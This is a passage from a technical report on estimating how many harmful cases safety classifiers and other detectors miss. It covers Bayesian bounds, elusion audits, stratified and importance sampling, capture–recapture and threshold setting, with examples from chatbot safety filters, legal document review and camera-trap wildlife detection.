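A Bayesian analysis combines the test results with a prior, which describes what the team believed about the miss rate before the test. A common choice is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which acts like *a* earlier misses and *b* earlier catches. After *n* more catches and no misses, the distribution becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

When the data contain few or no misses, the result depends heavily on the prior. After 100 cases with no misses, the true miss rate has a 95% chance of being below the value shown in the table.

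| Prior | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all miss rates equally likely | 2.9% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard "neutral" prior | 1.9% |
| Beta(1, 199), like one miss in 200 earlier cases | 1.0% |

The last prior gives the same bound as 299 clean cases with no prior. That is reasonable if the 200 earlier cases resemble the new ones. If the earlier cases were in English and the new ones are in Swahili, the prior assumes the detector works about equally well in both languages, which the test was meant to check.

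Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for using prior knowledge openly instead of relying on a cautious bound. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the cautious rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate made the danger look smaller, giving her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% when the estimate included medical experts' knowledge.

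This is a good argument against putting a worst-case bound into a later calculation, such as a forecast of how many reports will be correct. It is a weaker argument against using one in a release test, where the people who choose the prior may also want the detector to pass. A team that uses a Bayesian bound should publish the prior and also show the result under a sceptical prior.

### What the bound covers

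A bound applies only to the population that the cases came from. Kaur explains that a type of case that almost never appears in the test could make up most of the cases in use. A test with no misses therefore puts no bound on the miss rate in use unless something links the two populations. More cases from the same source would narrow the interval but wouldn't provide that link.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) shows how much the source can matter for a single detector.

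| Malicious records | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2% | 83.7% to 88.4% |
| Altered versions | 97.0% | 96.1% to 97.7% |
| Synthetic | 99.9% | 99.3% to 100% |

The intervals are narrow, and none of them overlap. A team that tested only on the synthetic records would have reported a miss rate of 0.1%, even though the detector missed 13.8% of the original records.

### Working through a published figure

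In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter their company, Verily, had built to find messages from people in a mental-health crisis. It caught 891 of 900 crisis messages, a recall of 99.0%. The exact confidence interval for the miss rate is 0.5% to 1.9%.

The study also counts the filter's errors by category, both for all messages and for flagged messages only. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the number of messages in each category that the filter failed to flag at all.

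| Type of crisis | Messages not flagged | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 5 of 125 | 4.0% | 1.3% to 9.1% |
| Suicide | 3 of 126 | 2.4% | 0.5% to 6.8% |
| Violence towards others | 0 of 119 | 0% | 0% to 3.1% |
| All crisis messages | 9 of 900 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.9% |

The ninth missed message was about neglect. The overall result supports a claim that the miss rate is below 2%, but for messages about suicide alone, the test can't rule out a miss rate of 6%.

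Both claims are about simulated messages written by language models. The messages were all in English, each stood alone, and 91% stated the risk explicitly. The two clinicians who labelled them agreed almost perfectly (*κ* = 0.99), which suggests few were hard to judge. The intervals also treat the messages as independent. If the messages came in groups of ten similar ones with *ρ* = 0.3, the overall interval would be nearly twice as wide.

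On a second set, from NVIDIA, the filter missed 7 of 397 crisis messages, which gives an interval of 0.7% to 3.6% for the miss rate. Its false-positive rate was 14.1%, up from 0.8% on the first set. Verily can therefore claim a low miss rate on two sets of single English messages, but not that the filter finds 99% of users in crisis. Nelson and colleagues call for tests on patient data before anyone uses the filter in healthcare.

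Many published results don't give enough detail for this kind of check. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave both exact counts for a harm rate. Anthropic reports that, in a test on "hundreds" of synthetic prompts, its classifier detected 94.8% of nuclear-weapons queries with no false positives. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of prompts as more than 300.

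We can roughly reconstruct the counts. Anthropic gives an overall accuracy of 96.2%, and since there were no false positives, the other 3.8% must all be misses. Those misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so about 73% of all prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, the classifier missed about 11 of 219 harmful ones, giving an interval of roughly 2.5% to 9% for the miss rate. It wrongly flagged none of about 81 harmless prompts, so its true false-positive rate on such prompts could be as high as 3.6%.

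## Estimating what was missed among items never flagged

A test on known cases can't measure how often a detector misses harms that nobody has reported or flagged. To look for those, the team has to read some of the traffic its detector passed as harmless.

A good time to estimate misses is during a shadow run, when the detector scores real traffic but nobody relies on the results yet. Reviewing only the flagged items would show the team the detector's precision but not what it missed. The measurement is harder once the detector is live, because users whose requests are blocked may reword them or leave.

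### Reading a random sample

In the running example, the detector caught 80 of 100 harmful conversations and missed the other 20, which are among 9,989,920 unflagged ones. If the team reads 10,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random, there is a 98% chance that the sample includes none of the 20.

By the rule of three, a clean sample of 10,000 means that at most about 0.03% of the unflagged conversations are harmful. But 0.03% of 9.99 million is about 3,000 misses, and with that many the detector would have caught only 80 of 3,080 cases, a recall of about 3%. The audit therefore can't rule out a recall of 3%, even though the true recall is 80%.

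Write *T* for the number of correct flags, *U* for the number of unflagged items, and *e* for the share of unflagged items that are true cases. Then

recall = *T* / (*T* + *eU*)

Because *U* is so large, even a tiny *e* can mean many misses. To show that recall is at least 50%, the team would need to check a sample of about 374,000 conversations and find no misses. This detector would have only a 47% chance of passing that test, because a sample that large would often include at least one of the 20 misses.

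Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, worked out how social media platforms could report recall under a European law that requires "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation. Estimating a share of 1% to within a fifth of its value requires labeling about 9,500 randomly chosen items, and a share of 0.1% requires about 96,000. For 20 misses among 9.99 million unflagged conversations, the same calculation gives 48 million labels, almost five times the number of conversations, so in practice the team would have to read most of them.

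Random sampling is more useful when the harm is common. In *Beyond Simulations*, the study of the mental-health chatbot Ash mentioned earlier, clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 6 of 600 random conversations, or 1%. The 600 came from a set of 20,000 that a language model also searched for such cases. Among the conversations the model picked out, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that Ash's safety classifier had missed. If 1% of the 20,000 were true cases, there were about 200, and the classifier missed about 40% of them.

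Six cases are too few to make that 40% reliable. The classifier had also flagged 456 of the conversations the model picked out, and clinicians did not check those. If all 456 were real, the miss rate would be about 15%. The study instead emphasises that the chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations.

### The elusion test

Lawyers have a similar problem when software sorts millions of documents for a lawsuit and sets most of them aside as irrelevant. They read a random sample of the discarded documents and calculate the share that is relevant, which they call elusion. According to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*, one US court required this test for a simple keyword search.

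Elusion, the *e* in the formula above, is easily confused with the miss rate. In the running example, elusion is 0.0002% and the miss rate is 20%. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a classifier to find posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners. People checked 361 unflagged posts and found 6 disclosures. The paper reports this as a "false negative rate" of 1.7%, but it is the elusion. Applied to all 34,987 unflagged posts, it implies about 580 missed disclosures. If the classifier had correctly flagged 1,000 disclosures, its miss rate would be 37%.

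An elusion test can give a good estimate of recall when relevant documents are plentiful. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, a professional association for legal document review, gives an example with 30,000 relevant documents found and 100,000 discarded. Reviewers read 383 of the discarded documents and find 5 relevant ones. That implies about 1,300 missed documents and a recall of 96%, with an interval of roughly 91% to 99%.

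A standard sample size can be too small when the target is rarer. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. In the running example, two percentage points is 200,000 unflagged conversations. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, warn that samples of this size may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

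The test also misses relevant documents that a reviewer wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with a hypothetical example.

| Documents | Number | Relevant in a sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and accepted | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Reviewed and rejected | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Never reviewed | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

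Recall appears to be 76% (250,000 of 330,000) when estimated from only the sample of unreviewed documents, but it is 37% (225,000 of 605,000) when estimated from all three samples. The article is by an adviser to plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but it also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave that found a similar gap. In that study, an elusion test gave a recall of 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection gave 64%.

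A safety team likewise needs to sample both the unflagged stream and the flags its reviewers dismissed. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case that dealt with this by grouping the documents reviewers had rejected with those the search never found.

Auditors should not know whether the detector flagged the conversation they are reviewing. Grossman and Cormack compare auditors who do know to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. If every conversation in an audit is unflagged, auditors will soon expect them all to be harmless. Mixing in flagged conversations and hiding the detector's scores makes it harder to guess which ones were flagged.

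### Sampling more from the high scores

A stratified sample divides the unflagged stream into bands by detector score and takes more labels from the bands where misses are more likely. If band *h* has *N*ₕ conversations, and reviewers find *x*ₕ misses among the *n*ₕ they read, then

estimated misses = Σ *N*ₕ × (*x*ₕ / *n*ₕ)

Suppose most of the 20 misses in the running example scored fairly high, and the team can afford 30,000 labels.

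| Score band | Conversations | Real misses | Labelled | Found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 12 | 10,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 6 | 15,000 | 1 | 6 |
| Low | 9,889,920 | 2 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 9,989,920 | 20 | 30,000 | 13 | 18 |

The estimated recall is 80 out of 98, or 82%, close to the true 80%. Stratifying improved the estimate a great deal, since a simple random sample of 30,000 would probably have found no misses. But it did not provide a useful guarantee, because the 5,000 clean labels in the low band still allow for about 5,900 misses there.

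The best number of labels for a band depends on its size, *N*ₕ, and on how mixed it is. If a share *p*ₕ of its items are true cases, the ideal number is proportional to *N*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). Nobody knows *p*ₕ in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample in each band and using the results to divide the remaining labels. They add one imaginary true case and one imaginary harmless case to each pilot sample, so that a band whose pilot sample had no true cases still gets some of the remaining labels.

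In their simulation on 1.7 million news comments, stratifying reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. When they estimated how many personal attacks remained visible on six Reddit forums, it reduced the number by 15% to 42%. Moderators had removed at most 10% of the attacks on the politics forum and at most 84% on the legal advice forum. The figures are upper limits because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was an attack.

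Attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of the visible comments, so they were not rare by this report's standards. Wei and colleagues used eight bands of equal size on Reddit, but in the running example the highest such band would contain 1.25 million conversations. A team looking for a rarer harm therefore needs much narrower bands near the threshold.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces the bands with a separate probability for each item. The team draws *n* items, choosing item *i* with probability *q*ᵢ on each draw, and records *y*ᵢ = 1 if it is a true case and 0 if not. The estimate is

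estimated misses = (1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ

A harmful conversation that was twice as likely to be drawn as another counts half as much. Averaged over many audits, the estimate is correct even if the scores are poor, as long as every harmful conversation has some chance of being drawn.

*DISCount* (Perez, Maji and Sheldon, 2023) used this method to count roosting birds in weather-radar data and damaged buildings in satellite images. People checked a sample of days or images, favoring those with high detector counts. The researchers then multiplied the detector's total by the average ratio of true count to detected count. Without this correction, the detectors' totals were wrong by about 149% for birds and 136% for buildings.

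To reach an average error of 20%, DISCount needed about a third as many samples as random sampling. The paper's headline saving of 9 to 12 times also includes the time people save by checking a detector's boxes instead of drawing their own. An auditor who has to read a whole conversation would probably not save that time. The 95% confidence intervals in the bird task were too narrow, containing the right answer at most about 80% of the time.

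*Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by retraining the detector as new labels came in and never drawing the same item twice. Across 11 radar stations, the average error was 23% after 40 labelled days and 6% after 200. Counts taken directly from the retrained detector were still wrong by 279% after 40 days. The new method had lower errors than DISCount for the same number of labels, but the paper doesn't give a single figure for how many labels it saves.

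Online platforms already use importance sampling for harmful content. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, described its use at YouTube. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. Each post gets the weight

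number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives every post some chance of selection, even if its risk score is zero. In three policy areas, sampling by risk score and views found 6 to 11 times as many violating posts per label as sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the violation rates confidential, so it is unclear how rare these posts are.

A team can rely too heavily on the scores. In Pinterest's simulation, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself. This happens because low-scoring items then have almost no chance of selection, so the few that are selected and turn out to be violations get enormous weights.

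### Misses with low scores

Sampling by score reduces the labels needed only if missed cases tend to score higher than ordinary traffic. Some may not, like the hares in Japan that a model labelled as deer with about 97% confidence. Suppose 4 of the 20 misses score just below the threshold, and the other 16 use code words and score in the low band. With the same 30,000 labels, in about 99% of audits the team would find only the first 4 and estimate recall at 95%.

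In the other 1% of audits, the team would find a low-band case. That one case would stand for about 1,980 others, and the estimated recall would fall to about 4%. The estimated number of misses would be correct on average over many audits, but the estimate from almost any individual audit would be badly wrong.

One user of the chatbot Ash told it about a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later sent messages that mentioned only the shapes and colours, the safety classifier did not flag them. An audit that samples by that classifier's scores would be unlikely to pick those messages.

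Reviewing items just below the threshold doesn't solve this. In one month of the Ash study, clinicians also reviewed conversations that the classifier had missed and the language model had flagged in only one or two of four attempts. They found none in which a user at risk went without crisis resources. This is reassuring about borderline conversations but gives no evidence about those the model never flagged.

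To protect itself, a team can reserve part of the labeling budget for purely random draws. If a fifth of the labels are random, the audit should do at least about as well as a random sample a fifth of its size. The team can also choose conversations using something other than the detector's score, such as a different model that reads the user's whole history. The weighted estimate works with any set of known selection probabilities, so the team can combine several signals.

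### Mistakes made by the auditors

When misses are very rare, even careful reviewers can spoil the estimate. If they wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, a random sample of 10,000 from the unflagged stream will produce about ten false misses. Scaled up to the whole stream, these become about 10,000 missed conversations, and the estimated recall falls from 80% to under 1%.

Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction. If reviewers recognise a share *r* of true cases and wrongly mark a share *f* of harmless ones, then

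true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With a measured share of 0.2%, *r* = 90% and *f* = 0.1%, the true share is 0.11%. If *f* is really 0.15%, the true share is only 0.06%, so a small error in *f* halves the answer. When the true share is 0.0002%, nobody could measure *f* accurately enough for the correction to work. A second, independent review of every apparent miss is better, and it takes little work because there are so few.

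### Comparing two detectors

Wildlife biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of a population. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. A safety team can estimate the total number of true cases in the same way, by counting how many of the true cases found by one detector are also found by a second.

Suppose detector A finds 80 true cases, detector B finds 60, and 50 of these are the same. A found 50 of B's 60 cases, so its estimated recall is 50/60, or 83%. The estimated total is

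80 × 60 / 50 = 96

The detectors found 90 different cases between them, so the method gives an estimate of 6 more that both missed. The team only has to review flags, which takes much less work than reading the unflagged stream.

The calculation assumes that B is just as likely to find a case that A missed as one that A caught. In practice, a case that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. Suppose each detector finds 90% of 50 easy cases and 30% of 50 hard ones. Each finds 60 cases, and on average they share 45. The estimated total is then 80 when the true total is 100, and each detector's estimated recall is 75% when its true recall is 60%.

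A shared blind spot is worse. Suppose another 100 harmful conversations use code words that neither A nor B can recognise. The counts would still be 80, 60 and 50, and A's estimated recall would still be 83%. But with a true total of 200 instead of 100, A's actual recall would be only 40%.

Safety classifiers do appear to share weaknesses. Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, and all seven caught a larger share of the harmful requests that a chatbot refuses than of those it answers, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. If a team compared two of these monitors, their catches would probably overlap too much, which would make recall look too high, especially for the requests that the chatbot answers.

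Adding more detectors helps when cases differ in difficulty. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a method that, in its basic form, uses the cases found exactly once and exactly twice to estimate the number never found:

cases never found ≈ (found once)² / (2 × found twice)

If exactly one of five detectors finds each of 20 cases, and exactly two find each of another 25, the estimate is that all five missed 20²/(2 × 25), or 8, more cases. But no version of the method can count cases that none of the detectors could ever find.

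Another remedy is to make the second search independent by design. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), a study of disease records, adds a group of people who are selected independently of the original records and tested accurately. This removes the shared blind spot, but the study's simulations had 100 true cases among 1,000 people. At one case per 100,000 conversations, an independent random group would usually contain no cases, the same problem as in the simple audit.

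### Reports, incidents and planted cases

People can notice harms that every detector misses. If reviewers confirm 40 harmful conversations reported by users, and the detector had flagged 30 of them, its recall on reported harm is 75%. The team must count only reports that the detector did not prompt. If a flag leads a moderator to contact someone, who then files a report, counting that report will make recall look too high.

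Reported cases are not typical of all cases. Dobi and colleagues point out that people often don't report content they were looking for. They also found that the prevalence of violations was only weakly correlated with confirmed reports. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a poison has no reason to report the conversation. Reports are more useful for messaging services, where the victim of a fraud or threat can report it.

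Few incidents come to light through the police, hospitals or the press, and those that do are usually reported late. They are still valuable because their discovery doesn't depend on how the detector scored the conversation. For each incident, the team should check whether the detector received the conversation and what score it gave. If the score was very low, the team can search the unflagged stream for similar conversations, which may reveal a group of harmful ones that the detector also scored very low.

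The team can also plant known harmful conversations, which statisticians call seeding. Some can go in at the start of the chain, as described earlier, and others in the audit sample to test the reviewers. If reviewers recognise 40 of 50 planted cases, they overlook about 20%. Finding 12 real misses in the audit therefore suggests that there are about 15 in the conversations they read.

Like the generated test cases discussed earlier, planted cases can't cover unknown kinds of harm and may be easier to recognise than real ones. The reviewers' own miss rate is therefore probably at least 20%.

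### Combining model labels with human labels

A team might have a strong language model read a million unflagged conversations and ask people to check some of its verdicts. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines the two sets of labels without assuming that the model is accurate. For a simple share, the estimate is

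share the model marks as harmful + average of (human label − model label) in a random sample

Suppose the model marks 1.2% of a million conversations as containing a fairly common harm. In a random sample of 10,000 of these conversations, the model marks 120 and people mark 100. The correction is −0.2 percentage points, so the estimate is 1.0%.

Using the model's labels along with the human labels makes the estimate more precise. If the two disagree on 40 of the 10,000 items that humans labeled, the 95% interval is about ±0.13 percentage points. With the human labels alone, it would be ±0.20 points, and the team would need about 24,000 human labels to narrow it to ±0.13.

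A poor model's errors can make the interval wider than human labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving less weight to the model's labels when they are inaccurate. Hamilton and colleagues found that an estimator based on prediction-powered inference was less accurate than Active Measurement on their counting task, partly because it picked items for human labeling at random instead of picking those whose labels would be most useful.

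Having a language model read everything can reveal many new misses, but when harms are rare, a small random sample can't confirm that the model found them all. In the running example, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would almost certainly contain none of the 20 misses. So if the model overlooked 10 of them, the human labels wouldn't reveal this, and the correction would be zero.

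### Privacy and reviewer welfare

A random audit of the unflagged stream mostly exposes harmless conversations to strangers. At two minutes each, reading the 374,000 conversations needed to show a recall of 50% would take about seven years of full-time work, and on average fewer than one of them would be harmful. Sampling by score requires reading far fewer private conversations, but more of what reviewers read is distressing. At Pinterest's rates, a reviewer would see 6 to 11 times as many violating posts per label.

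At Pinterest, a language model does most of the labelling and trained professionals check its decisions. The model sees the content and its metadata but not the user's identity, and the records have access controls and time limits. This protects users and reviewers, but a language model may miss the same harms as the detector. In the Ash study, the model that searched the conversations found all six cases in the random sample, but with so few cases its true recall could be as low as 54%.

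Pinterest also never uses its audit labels to act against a post or a user. That rule limits the intrusion, but it is harder to defend when an auditor reads a private message from someone who may be about to die. Before the audit begins, a team should decide who will handle such a case, how quickly, and whether they may identify the user.

The team won't be able to review some conversations because of a customer's contract or a user's privacy settings. The audit's results then apply only to the traffic the team could sample. If the team can't read 30% of the traffic, it should report the miss rate there as unmeasured, since people who want to hide something may prefer services that nobody can audit.

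## Choosing a threshold and a review workload

Lowering a detector's threshold reduces its misses but gives reviewers more to read. In the running example, the detector caught 80 of the 100 harmful conversations among 10 million and flagged about 10,080 in total. The table adds a stricter and a looser threshold, with invented recall and false-positive rates, and assumes that each flag takes two minutes to review.

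| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Flagged | Missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | 1,060 | 40 | 35 hours |
| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 10,080 | 20 | 336 hours |
| Loose | 90% | 1% | 100,090 | 10 | 3,336 hours |

Going from the strict threshold to the middle one catches 20 more cases and adds about 9,000 false flags, or 450 for each extra catch. Going from the middle threshold to the loose one catches only 10 more cases and adds about 90,000 false flags, or 9,000 for each extra catch. The loose queue averages about 1,100 false flags per catch overall, which understates the number for each of the last ten catches by a factor of about eight.

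A longer queue helps only if reviewers have time to read it. Suppose they have 168 hours, enough for half of the middle threshold's queue. If they read flags in order of arrival, they will find about 40 cases, fewer than the 60 they would have found in 35 hours with the strict threshold. Reading the highest-scoring flags first avoids this, because the strict threshold's 1,060 flags are then at the top of the queue.

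### The cost rule

Let C_fp be the cost of a false flag, C_fn the extra cost of missing a harmful conversation instead of flagging it, and *p* the probability that a given conversation is harmful. Flagging it costs (1 − *p*)C_fp on average, and leaving it costs *p*C_fn. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 wasted reviews, the team should flag any conversation with a probability of harm above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Misses and wasted reviews together are then as bad as about 41,000 wasted reviews at the strict threshold, 30,000 at the middle one and 110,000 at the loose one. The loose threshold is better than the middle one only if a miss is worse than 9,000 wasted reviews.

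Any choice of threshold implies a judgment about how many hours of reading a death is worth, though nobody can say exactly what that number should be. A team that picks the middle threshold from this table is acting as if one miss is as bad as somewhere between 450 and 9,000 wasted reviews. Working out that range gives the people responsible specific numbers to debate.

The harm from a false flag also depends on what the flag triggers. If wrongly suspending an account is as bad as 100 wasted reviews, the threshold for suspension is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The same detector can therefore need a much higher threshold for acting automatically than for sending a conversation to a reviewer.

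### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule needs calibrated scores. If a detector is calibrated, about one in 1,000 of the conversations it scores at 0.001 is harmful. Many detectors are not calibrated, because their developers trained them on data in which harm was common.

Suppose half of the training examples were harmful, but only one conversation in 100,000 is harmful in use. Correcting a score then means dividing the odds it implies by about 100,000. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 in the training data but a probability of only about 0.1% in use. A team that applied the 0.1% threshold to the uncorrected scores would flag a very large number of harmless conversations. The correction works only if the training examples were realistic and only the proportion of harmful ones was wrong.

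Calibration can also fail at a new site. In tests by Inoshita and colleagues, a standard adjustment brought confidence closer to accuracy in two Japanese regions but widened the gap in Wakayama. Checking calibration is also slow, because reviewers would find only about ten harmful conversations among 10,000 whose true probability of harm is 0.1%.

A team can choose a threshold without calibrated scores if it has good estimates of recall and the false-positive rate at each candidate threshold. It can then compare total costs, as above, using any score that tends to rank harmful conversations above harmless ones.

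### One threshold at ten cameras

In *Streamlining camera trap image workflows with MegaDetector©*, Martin and DeWitt (2025) looked for a threshold that would let staff at Ontario's natural resources ministry discard empty images without looking at them. They ran MegaDetector on 193,226 images from ten forest cameras. Staff had already found people or the animals they were monitoring in 12,530 of these, which the report calls "occupied".

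Filtering by score alone worked poorly. A threshold of 0.005 removed 38% of the images and lost 1.4% of the occupied ones (179). A threshold of 0.67 lost 14% (1,742). The researchers then added a rule that kept every image taken within 15 minutes of one that passed the threshold. This helped because pictures of animals come in clusters, and usually at least one in each cluster gets a high score. With this rule, the 0.67 threshold removed 83% of the images and lost only 0.8% of the occupied ones (104). Martin and DeWitt estimate that this would have cut human review time from 80 hours to 14.

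The table shows four of the thresholds they tried with the timing rule. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many more images each threshold removes than the one in the row above for every additional occupied image lost.

| Threshold | Images removed | Occupied images lost | Extra removed per extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 39% | 18 | |
| 0.43 | 69% | 43 | about 2,300 |
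| 0.67 | 83% | 104 | about 450 |
| 0.81 | 86% | 379 | about 24 |

Raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.81 saves little work and more than triples the losses, so 0.67 is a sensible choice for these cameras. But the researchers chose it using the same images that gave the 0.8% figure, so losses at new cameras could be higher.

They already varied widely among the ten.

| Camera | Images removed | Share of all images | Occupied images lost | Share of occupied images |
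|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp Creek Road | 24,486 | 96% | 3 | 2.3% |
| Cow River | 34,332 | 77% | 3 | 0.1% |
| Lawgrave Lake | 15 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| Barrett | 147 | 9% | 56 | 4.5% |

The Barrett camera accounted for more than half of all the losses. The filter spared staff only 91 empty images there and lost 56 occupied ones, so staff would have done better to look at every picture from that camera. A company that applies one threshold to all its products could also have a product where the detector saves little work and misses many cases.

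The right threshold also changed with the season. Before applying the timing rule, Martin and DeWitt got 86% recall with a threshold of 0.67 in summer, but needed a threshold of 0.16 to match it in a small test on snowy images from 12 other cameras. Using the summer threshold in winter would have missed more animals.

A safety team could copy the timing rule by having reviewers look at an account's other recent conversations whenever the detector flags one of them. This adds little work because few accounts are flagged. It can't help when none of an account's conversations score highly, just as the timing rule could not recover a visit in which every picture scored badly. The 104 lost images came from 23 events and included 45 of the 140 pictures of mammals that staff could not identify, but none of the 1,343 pictures of people.

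### A strict threshold that gained nothing

Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis*, tested a model that identifies British mammals on pictures from a Chester Zoo project, mostly taken in people's gardens at night. The sample had 177 records of hedgehogs, 49 of foxes and 8 of badgers. They tested the model at four thresholds, then retrained it with 2,341 more images and retested it on the same sample.

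| Threshold | Hedgehog recall before retraining | Hedgehog recall after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 20% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 40% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 38% |
| 0.95 | 12% | 30% |

Every hedgehog detection was correct, at every threshold tested, both before and after retraining. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.95 therefore lost hedgehogs without removing any false detections. Thresholds below 0.65 would be the obvious next ones to try, but the study does not report results for them.

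Retraining the model raised hedgehog recall more than lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.65 did. Retraining raised recall from 12% to 30% at the 0.95 threshold, while lowering the threshold without retraining raised it only to 20%. Even with both changes, the model missed 56% of the hedgehogs. If the extra training images came from the same gardens as the test pictures, the gain from retraining would probably be smaller elsewhere.

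Fox recall rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Badger recall rose at the three lower thresholds but fell from 75% to 62% at 0.95. With eight badgers, that fall means one fewer animal detected, so it may be due to chance. But retraining can change the scores a model gives, so a team should choose its threshold again after each retraining.

Hitchcock and colleagues recommend that people check every picture that the species model labels blank or classifies with low confidence. This would recover many of the missed hedgehogs, but people would again have to do much of the work.

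### Setting uncertain cases aside

In selective prediction, a model abstains from labeling items when its confidence is too low, and its accuracy is measured on the items it does label. Inoshita and colleagues report results for several levels of abstention in Wakayama, the region where their models did worst. The last column, calculated from their figures, assumes that experts correctly label everything the model sets aside.

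| Share set aside | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy on everything, with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| 10% | 62.9% | 66.6% |
| 30% | 71.7% | 80.2% |
| 50% | 81.5% | 90.8% |

Setting cases aside doesn't improve the model, so it helps only if someone labels them. If the team discards the least certain half instead, the share of all animals labeled correctly falls from 59% to 41%.

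Expert labeling improves accuracy more when the items are chosen by confidence. Having experts label a random half would bring overall accuracy to about 80%, compared with 91% for the least certain half.

The remaining errors are those the model made with high confidence, such as labelling hares as deer. The model's confidence reflects how much better one of its five species fits the image than the other four. If a hare in an unfamiliar place resembles the deer in the training data, the model can label it a deer with high confidence. Finding these errors requires checking some of the confident labels too, as in the random audits described earlier.

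For a harm detector, abstention means using two thresholds. In the running example, the team could automatically block the 1,060 conversations above the strict threshold and send the 9,020 between the strict and middle thresholds to reviewers. The reviewers would find 20 harmful conversations, but the system would block 1,000 harmless ones and still miss the 20 harmful ones below the middle threshold.

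### Setting a threshold for a recall target

Sometimes a team starts from a required recall, such as 95%, rather than from costs. It could pick the highest threshold that catches 95% of its known cases, but with few cases, that threshold may reach 95% partly by luck. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced a method that corrects for this and can keep the average miss rate within a chosen limit.

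The team first collects *n* true cases that it did not use for training and runs the detector on them. It then chooses the highest threshold at which

(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target miss rate

The numerator includes an extra 1 because the next case might be a miss. With 199 cases and a target of 5%, the team can allow nine misses, because (9 + 1)/200 is exactly 5%, so it sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) applies the same idea to lung scans, where the target is the average share of nodules missed in a new scan.

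The method is not much stricter than it has to be. *ReCIRC* (2026) restates a result that, under mild conditions, the average miss rate is at most 2/(*n* + 1) below the target. With *n* = 199 cases and a 5% target, the average would be between 4% and 5%, so reviewers would not face a much longer queue than the target requires.

The guarantee limits only the average miss rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is over both the cases used to set the threshold and the next case. The formula allows a 5% target with only 19 cases if the detector catches them all. If many teams did this, their average miss rate would be at most 5%, but about 38% of them could have a threshold whose true miss rate was above 5%, and about 14% could have one above 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that a particular threshold misses fewer than 5% takes at least 59 cases,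 as calculated earlier.

The method also assumes that the known cases and the next case are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same traffic meet this condition. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may not meet it, and extends the method to such data. Deployment shift breaks the assumption, so in Ontario, a threshold set on summer pictures would have had no guarantee for snowy ones.

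For a rare-harm detector, the assumption can fail even before any shift occurs. A team's known cases often come from user reports or earlier flags, so they leave out harms that nobody noticed. The method then controls the average miss rate only for cases like the known ones. It also doesn't limit false flags, and a weak detector might have to flag almost everything to reach 95% recall.

### What companies publish

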